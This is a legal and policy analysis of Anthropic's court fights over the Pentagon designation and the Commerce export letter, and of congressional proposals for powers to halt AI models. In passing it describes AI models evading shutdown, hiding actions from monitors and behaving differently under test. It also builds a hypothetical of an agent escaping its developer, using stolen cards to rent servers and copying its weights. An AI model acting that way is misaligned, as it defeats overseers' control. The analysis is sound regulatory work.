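Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

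The second statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with the catch-all "otherwise manipulate". A supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first if national security is urgently at stake. Hegseth invoked that exception.

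A company must challenge a section 4713 decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, but it can challenge a section 3252 decision in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco. The San Francisco case also covered the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

### Retaliation and due process in California

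Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the section 3252 designation and both announcements. It did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude. If officials were worried about the chain of command, Lin wrote, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, finding no genuine dispute over the important facts.

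To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found much of her evidence in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because the company acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The announcements also came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

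The government replied that it had reacted to Anthropic's position on the contract, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty and faced action only after it rejected the Pentagon's terms. The argument about timing is reasonable, but Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic high security clearances. She also doubted that the government believed Anthropic might sabotage its systems. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and on 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model at the time.

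The due process claim was based on the Fifth Amendment, which usually requires the government to hear a person's objections before taking away liberty or property. Damage to a person's reputation triggers this requirement only if the person also loses a legal right, which in Anthropic's case was the right to compete for government work. Lin found that the government had taken away that right without notice and had shown no urgency to justify doing so.

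A hearing could also have corrected a factual mistake. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government had no evidence to the contrary and stopped making the claim.

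The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. This worry is less far-fetched, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust this particular company. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon, defended its view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

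Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, and that the statute did not let Hegseth cut the company off from contractors whose work was unconnected to sensitive systems. The Pentagon admitted making procedural errors.

### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case proceeded. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

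On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered its motive irrelevant. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, which uses the word "adversary".

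Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and the company's theoretical ability to supply updates. The court also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems. According to Lin's order, one refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

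Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's reading also creates a problem for AI safety, because developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests and could count as supply-chain risks for doing so.

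The two courts applied different definitions of supply-chain risk, so their differing conclusions about it don't contradict each other. What they said about the Constitution is harder to reconcile. Katsas found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, caused the designation. He noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin had also considered the continuing negotiations and concluded that officials were willing to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public. Both readings are possible, but Lin's better explains the harsh announcements, while Katsas's better explains why years of advocacy had brought no punishment.

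The courts also differed on due process. The majority held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. On 4 June, three months after it learned of the designation, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is odd if the threat was urgent. The government could answer that replacing software takes time and that it urgently needed to avoid becoming more dependent on Claude.

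### What remains in force

The two courts ruled on different government actions, so some reports describe Anthropic as having won and others as having lost. The position in late November was as follows.

| Government action | Court | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | San Francisco | Lin blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | San Francisco | Lin blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
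| Designation under section 3252 | San Francisco | Lin blocked it in March and set it aside in August |
| Designation under section 4713 | Washington | In force since March; the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, and the injunction in March did not change that. But other agencies can buy from Anthropic, and a military contractor can use Claude for unrelated work. Contractors may be unsure what counts as unrelated. National Law Review gives the example of an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a military contract, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

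The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. Lin's August ruling included a permanent injunction, and nothing further has happened in the California case, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November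 the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's action affected far more people than the Pentagon's. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide. American users also lost access, although the letter did not mention them.

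The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The public had no independent assessment to settle the dispute.

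Ten days earlier, the President had signed the executive order on voluntary testing. Its clause against mandatory licensing did not stop Commerce from using its existing powers, but a company that had read the clause would not have expected to need a licence so soon.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A user of the models sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

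### How export law reached a chatbot

Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The department normally controls exports by publishing general rules, but it can also tell one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Exporting without a required licence can be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

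According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter could cover foreigners in the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, so the letter's validity inside the United States depended largely on whether answering someone's question counts as releasing the model.

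Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably isn't an export. A user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, source code or design. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it.

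The government's best answer is that people can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. If a rival can copy much of what makes a model valuable through ordinary use, the distinction between a service and a technology becomes weaker. But a single question reveals very little, and the letter was not limited to people who sent a suspicious number of questions.

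Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a tool for attacking computers might qualify. This theory better fits the government's worry about dangerous answers. But it would justify blocking only those answers, unless Anthropic's safeguards were so poor that nothing short of a complete ban would work. The letter also named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers might help to make.

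The government could also argue that providing the service to users outside the United States sends technology abroad. But the weights stayed on the company's computers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could reply that the members only wanted to remove doubt.

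The two rules that the letter cited raise further problems. The first covers military intelligence work by a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the letter applied equally to a British teacher. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technology. It gives informing a person that a licence is required as an example of such a control, which helps the government. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process with public comment. Commerce could have used that process to put model weights on its control list, as the Biden administration had done, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the earlier rule.

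### What a court could have reviewed

In *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, the users argued that Commerce could not treat access to a hosted model as a release, and that the models and their answers were informational materials. A sanctions law protects such materials, but Commerce had not relied on it. Anthropic could plausibly have used the export rules' own exception for widely distributed software, according to Harvard Law Review.

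*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) seemed likely to help the users. Before that decision, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, so a judge who thought that using a chatbot was not a "release" would not have to defer to Commerce.

But *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the APA's main requirements, including public comment and judicial review. Users therefore cannot bring the ordinary claims that an agency acted arbitrarily or misread its statute. Lin relied on those claims for much of her ruling on section 3252, so she would have had fewer grounds for reviewing the June letter.

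Two narrower routes remain. A person can claim that an export decision violates the Constitution, as Philip Karn did over encryption. Anthropic might have claimed retaliation again. It could have pointed out that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth cited the letter as proof that he was right to expel the company from the Pentagon. But it would have had to show that its speech caused the letter, and a warning from one of its own investors could plausibly have prompted it instead.

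The other route is to claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or completely outside their legal powers. This is much harder than showing that they misread the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything else but rejected its *ultra vires* claim against the President's order. A judge hearing such a claim over the export letter might still interpret the statute independently, because *Loper Bright* also drew on the courts' traditional duty to say what the law is. This is uncertain because *Loper Bright* did not involve a law exempt from the APA.

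The word "release" also appears in Commerce's own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered judgement. Commerce would have trouble meeting that test because its 2016 explanation supported the opposite reading.

### A precaution or a licence without rules

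The argument for the letter is that a serious weakness in a public model may not leave time for a hearing. Attackers can exploit it as soon as they learn of it, and explaining the problem in public could help them. A company with technical knowledge and a financial interest in Anthropic's success had also warned the government. Congress has given the executive broad powers over exports because courts and public comment are slow. Commerce could easily restore access to a hosted model later, but nobody could have undone a major cyberattack.

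But the letter was a licence requirement in the strict sense, imposed on one company without any of the rules that usually accompany a licence. Unlike a drug company applying to the FDA, Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Applicants for an export licence also normally describe the recipient and intended use, which makes little sense for a service open to the general public. Rozenshtein, who thought the legal basis plausible, called the letter "standardless" and wanted Congress to write a proper framework if the government was going to switch frontier models on and off.

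Urgency can justify suspending access to a model before holding a hearing, but it does not justify skipping the hearing. Suppose someone reports a weakness in the model made by Larkfield, the invented company. If the weakness is serious, each day of public access causes an expected $100 million of damage. Suspending access costs users $20 million a day whether or not the weakness is serious. Officials should therefore suspend access at once if they think there is more than a 20% chance that it is serious. But if it turns out to be minor, a hearing on the third day could limit the loss to $60 million, while an 18-day suspension would cost $360 million.

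### The missing safeguards

The letter lacked several protections that would not have delayed it. Commerce could have made the requirement expire unless officials renewed it with reasons. It could have stated what Anthropic had to fix and had an independent evaluator check the disputed weakness within days. It could also have applied the same test to competing models, which would have answered the suspicion that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. If a court had treated the models' answers as speech, the letter would have failed to meet the *Freedman* safeguards, because it set no deadline for a decision and did not require the government to prove its case in court.

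Officials could also have published a summary of their reasons, naming the type of danger but keeping the method secret, as developers can in their redacted reports under SB 53. According to Just Security, other companies would also have learned from such guidance whether their models might be next.

In an essay that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such protection would benefit Anthropic, but also any competitor that fell out with a later administration.

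The Commerce Department ended the suspension by withdrawing its requirement, a week after users sued. Anthropic and the government had both signalled early that they wanted a quick solution. Anthropic was losing business, and a long ban could have made customers abroad doubt whether they could depend on any American model. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but negotiation probably mattered more. The withdrawal also made a ruling on the letter less likely, because courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over. They can make an exception for short-lived actions that the government is likely to repeat against the same party, but a user would have to show that Commerce was likely to cut off their access again.

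## Proposals in Congress for a power to stop AI models

Five proposals would give the federal government a power designed to stop AI models, so that officials would not have to rely on procurement or export laws to restrict one. Two, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are bills that House members introduced on 23 July 2026. The other three are a draft that senators are negotiating, a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, and an outline by Representative Pramila Jayapal.

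Both House bills will expire if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both houses. Several Democrats want stronger versions of the bills.

### Officials act first

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers training and internal use as well as release. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's SB 53, including its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

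The Secretary must start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. He must justify the order with "adequate evidence", but he also decides whether the evidence is adequate.

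To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it on new findings. The developer can ask the federal district court in Washington to review the decision only after a final order. The court can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The Act would license the outside bodies that assess AI models, but not the models themselves. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

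The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure, but only after an incident.

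One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no damage. They include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last is so broad that it might include a coding agent that deletes a customer's files against instructions, although the order must be proportionate to the incident.

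The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime and would have no expiry date.

*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill being negotiated by the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. The bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how strong the government's blocking power should be.

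### A judge's order or a charter

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relies on a Politico report, the judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

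The draft would also require safety frameworks, public reports on new models and regular outside evaluation. NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers* adds that developers could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft turns a framework that the company published in June into bill text. The framework covers a company only if its models are very large and it also passes one of two financial tests: yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or yearly spending on AI research above $1 billion.

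Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still an outline, would license AI companies. Those worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would also have to show in government testing facilities that high-risk systems were safe before releasing them. Federal inspectors could directly order a shutdown.

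Jayapal's proposed authority could apply general conditions to small companies, but the largest would need approval by a vote in Congress. Having legislatures approve individual companies has a poor history. New York's legislature once granted bank charters one at a time, and politicians used them to reward their friends. In 1838 the state began letting any bank open if it met general conditions.

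The table compares the five designs. "Not reported" means that press accounts of an unpublished draft do not give the detail.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | Jayapal's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Introduced bill | Introduced bill | Unpublished draft | Private draft | Published outline |
| **Who is covered** | Any developer training a model with over 10^26 operations | Companies offering models that cost over $100 million in computing, with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from them | Developers of the most advanced models | Large developers, as in its June framework | "AI companies", not defined |
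| **Trigger** | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | A model judged unsafe | Imminent risk of similar size, from three causes | No charter or safety approval; none stated for shutdowns |
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | The government, details unsettled | A judge, at Commerce's request | Congress, a new authority and inspectors |
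| **Judge before or after** | After a final order | After | After | Before | Not stated |
| **Time limit** | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | Not reported | Not reported | Ten years for charters; none stated for shutdowns |
| **Appeal** | Hearing, then district court | Petition, then D.C. Circuit | Federal court | Not reported | Not stated |
| **Penalty for defying an order** | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day | Not reported | Not reported | Not stated |
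| **State law** | Displaces frontier safety laws; the November revision would displace only weaker ones | No clause displacing it | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some disclosure, evaluation and incident rules | Allows stricter laws |

### A disputed report about safeguards

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has already released its hacking-capable model. Its rival Brennock tells officials that a type of prompt gets around the safeguards. Larkfield replies that the model finds only minor software flaws when prompted this way, and that competing models can find them too. Larkfield is right, but officials cannot yet be sure.

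Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that day. The standard is high, but while the order was provisional, no court could check whether he had met it. The Act makes an exception for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Larkfield might struggle to fit a claim of retaliation into that exception, although courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims entirely.

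Larkfield's point about competing models might not help much either. The Act disregards information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model, the general kind of model that Larkfield and its competitors make.

The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A suspension that long under the FRONTIER Act could end before the Secretary had ruled on the hearing, and no judge would have to review it. If a suspension lasted the full 45 days and cost users $20 million a day, as in the earlier example, they would lose $900 million. The Secretary could reduce the loss by restricting only the hacking abilities or by granting Larkfield's request to lift the order. He must answer that request within 14 days.

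The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not allow any order, because nothing has happened yet. That is the correct result if Larkfield is right. If Brennock is right, the Act would be too slow, because attackers might have to cause $100 million in damage before the department could act, unless the department treated the attack as the model pursuing a goal that Larkfield did not intend.

A judge applying Anthropic's thresholds would probably refuse to suspend the model on Brennock's word alone. If the weakness were serious, Commerce would have to gather evidence and persuade the judge while attackers were exploiting it. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but the accounts of the draft do not describe an emergency procedure.

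Under Jayapal's outline, testers might have found the weakness before release. If they missed it, an inspector could order a shutdown. The outline sets no standard for that order and provides no appeal, so it offers the least protection against an unjustified stop. The Senate draft would let the government block a release, but it is unclear whether that power would cover a model already in public use.

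### An agent outside its developer's control

Now suppose an agent running on Larkfield's model has escaped the company's systems and is renting cloud servers with stolen card details. It has not hurt anyone. If it starts with ten servers and doubles that number every six hours, it will have 160 after a day and about 41,000 after three days.

The AI Kill Switch Act fits this case best if Larkfield sells the model, because the department can act on a loss of control without proving damage. It fits less well if the agent escaped during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company does not offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that a test ends once the agent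 escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing".

The FRONTIER Act covers unreleased models, and the Secretary could issue an order within hours, but only after determining that the agent might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That would be harder to show when the agent had ten servers than when it had 41,000. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make a similar case to a judge, which would take longer. Both proposals give an outside assessor up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk, which is too long for an agent spreading this quickly.

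The Senate draft's power to block a release would not help with a model that had already escaped. Jayapal's inspectors could act immediately.

But none of these orders would necessarily stop the agent. Larkfield can disable it by shutting down the service if the agent depends on a model that Larkfield hosts, but if the agent has copied the weights, the copies will keep running on servers that Larkfield does not control. An order under the FRONTIER Act also binds people who knowingly act together with the developer, but not a cloud company that unknowingly hosts a copy. Congress would need to add a power to make cloud companies find and remove copies.

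### Should only a judge be able to suspend a model?

The best argument for Anthropic's rule is that officials may misuse an emergency power. Judge Lin had found that the Pentagon retaliated against the company for its public statements, and the June letter gave Anthropic no hearing. A judge who must approve a suspension can ask for evidence before anyone loses access. The rule would also meet the strictest *Freedman* safeguard, which requires the government to go to court first.

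The draft would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model on their own. The FRONTIER Act's protection is narrower. The Act would be the only legal basis on which federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still use another law if they said the danger was smaller, so a developer could have less protection when its model was less dangerous.

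The cost of waiting for a judge depends on how quickly harm occurs. On the earlier figures, a serious weakness causes $100 million of damage a day and a suspension costs users $20 million a day. Suppose a court takes two days to rule and decides correctly. If the model cannot be suspended until then and the weakness is serious, the two days of access cause $200 million of damage and give users $40 million of benefits, a net loss of $160 million. The table shows the expected loss compared with making the right decision immediately.

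| Chance that the weakness is serious | Judge acts first | Officials act first, no court for 45 days | Officials act first, court decides within two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16 million | $810 million | $36 million |
| 50% | $80 million | $450 million | $20 million |
| 90% | $144 million | $90 million | $4 million |

The second column assumes that officials keep the order in force for all 45 days even if the weakness is minor. On these figures, Anthropic's rule does better than a 45-day order unless the weakness is very likely to be serious. But if two days of access could cause $100 billion of damage, the 45-day order would be better whenever the chance of a serious weakness was above about 0.9%.

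Letting officials act first and making them go to court within days would give most of the protection at much less risk. American surveillance law already does this in emergencies. The Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a court within seven days.

The thresholds are a separate problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not be enough to stop a model. Any fixed threshold excludes harms just below it, but a threshold of harm also has to be combined with a probability. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of killing 40 people and another has a 5% chance of killing 10,000, so the expected deaths are 32 and 500. If a judge required proof that the harm was more likely than not, the government could stop neither model, because 40 deaths would be below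 the threshold and 10,000 deaths would be too unlikely. Congress could avoid this by accepting a lower probability when the possible harm is larger.

The FRONTIER Act has almost the same thresholds, so this objection applies to it too. But it defines imminent risk more loosely, as any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could argue that a risk exists now even if the harm might come much later.

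The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the bill's thresholds are high and that Anthropic, which wrote it, would be subject to it. Anthropic told reporters that the policies were "sensible" and in line with its June framework. But the framework seems to have gone further. It called for a power to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines that rose with global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* quotes a June essay by Amodei that called for a power to "block or deter" release. Neither account mentions a requirement that the danger be imminent.

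Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl's sources, reports that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate deal on hold. Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

Anthropic's interest is a good reason to read the draft sceptically, but it does not make judicial approval a bad idea. The rule would protect Anthropic's competitors too, and the draft's audits and reporting would impose costs on Anthropic. The thresholds deserve more suspicion, because a high threshold benefits every large developer and the people a model might harm had no say in setting it.

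### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

The federal duties would be stricter in some ways. A developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the rule might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the Act would preempt the state laws as soon as it took effect, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar objection about outside assessors, because the market for them would take years to develop. Congress could prevent the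 gap by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect.

States would keep their general laws. California could continue investigating OpenAI, and Florida could continue asking a court to stop the company's frontier work, as long as both states relied on laws that did not target AI developers.

The bill grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Those laws would have included AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging. Critics in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* say that model development is what matters most for safety.

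On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would create a "federal floor", overriding weaker state laws but keeping stronger ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. By late November she had not published the revised text.

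A federal floor protects people in states that want stricter rules, but developers might then have to meet several standards. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would oppose a federal bill that stopped states from going further. His Kill Switch Act has no clause on state AI laws, though a federal order would still override a conflicting state order.

### Montana limits the regulator directly

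Montana enacted the Right to Compute Act in April 2025. It allows state and local governments to limit the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the limit is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

This resembles strict scrutiny, but a company does not have to show that its model is speech. If Montana officials ordered a data centre in Billings to stop running Larkfield's model because of Brennock's report, they would probably have to explain why blocking hacking requests was not enough. They would find it easier to justify shutting down servers that the escaped agent was using.

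The Act gives courts a demanding standard to apply but sets no deadline for a hearing and no expiry date for an emergency order. That standard could also prevent justified restrictions, because officials who suspect a danger they cannot measure may be unable to show that a limit is "demonstrably necessary", even if the possible harm is very large. Supporters can answer that without it, officials have little reason to count the benefits people lose when a technology is stopped.

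The Act does not bind the federal government, so it would not have stopped the Commerce Department's June letter. The Montana legislature could also repeal it or override it with a later law. Congress could borrow the standard by requiring federal officials to choose the narrowest restriction that would remove the danger. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow restrictions but does not clearly require them.

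### Making a stop power safer

When an order expires, officials must justify continuing it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company that had fixed the problem would need the department or a court to lift the order. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent the Secretary from restarting the 45 days on the same facts. But 45 days is a long time for a decision that may rest on one disputed report. A temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it.

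Publishing the reasons for an order would help other developers avoid the same mistake and help outsiders see whether officials treated competitors equally. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with sensitive details removed, but not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days. The Secretary could publish a short summary at the same time, naming the type of danger without explaining how to exploit it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline.

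A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but a law can also expire because of an unrelated dispute or one determined opponent. The federal programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because one senator blocked its extension, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 1. The agency that ran the programme would also carry out the AI Kill Switch Act.

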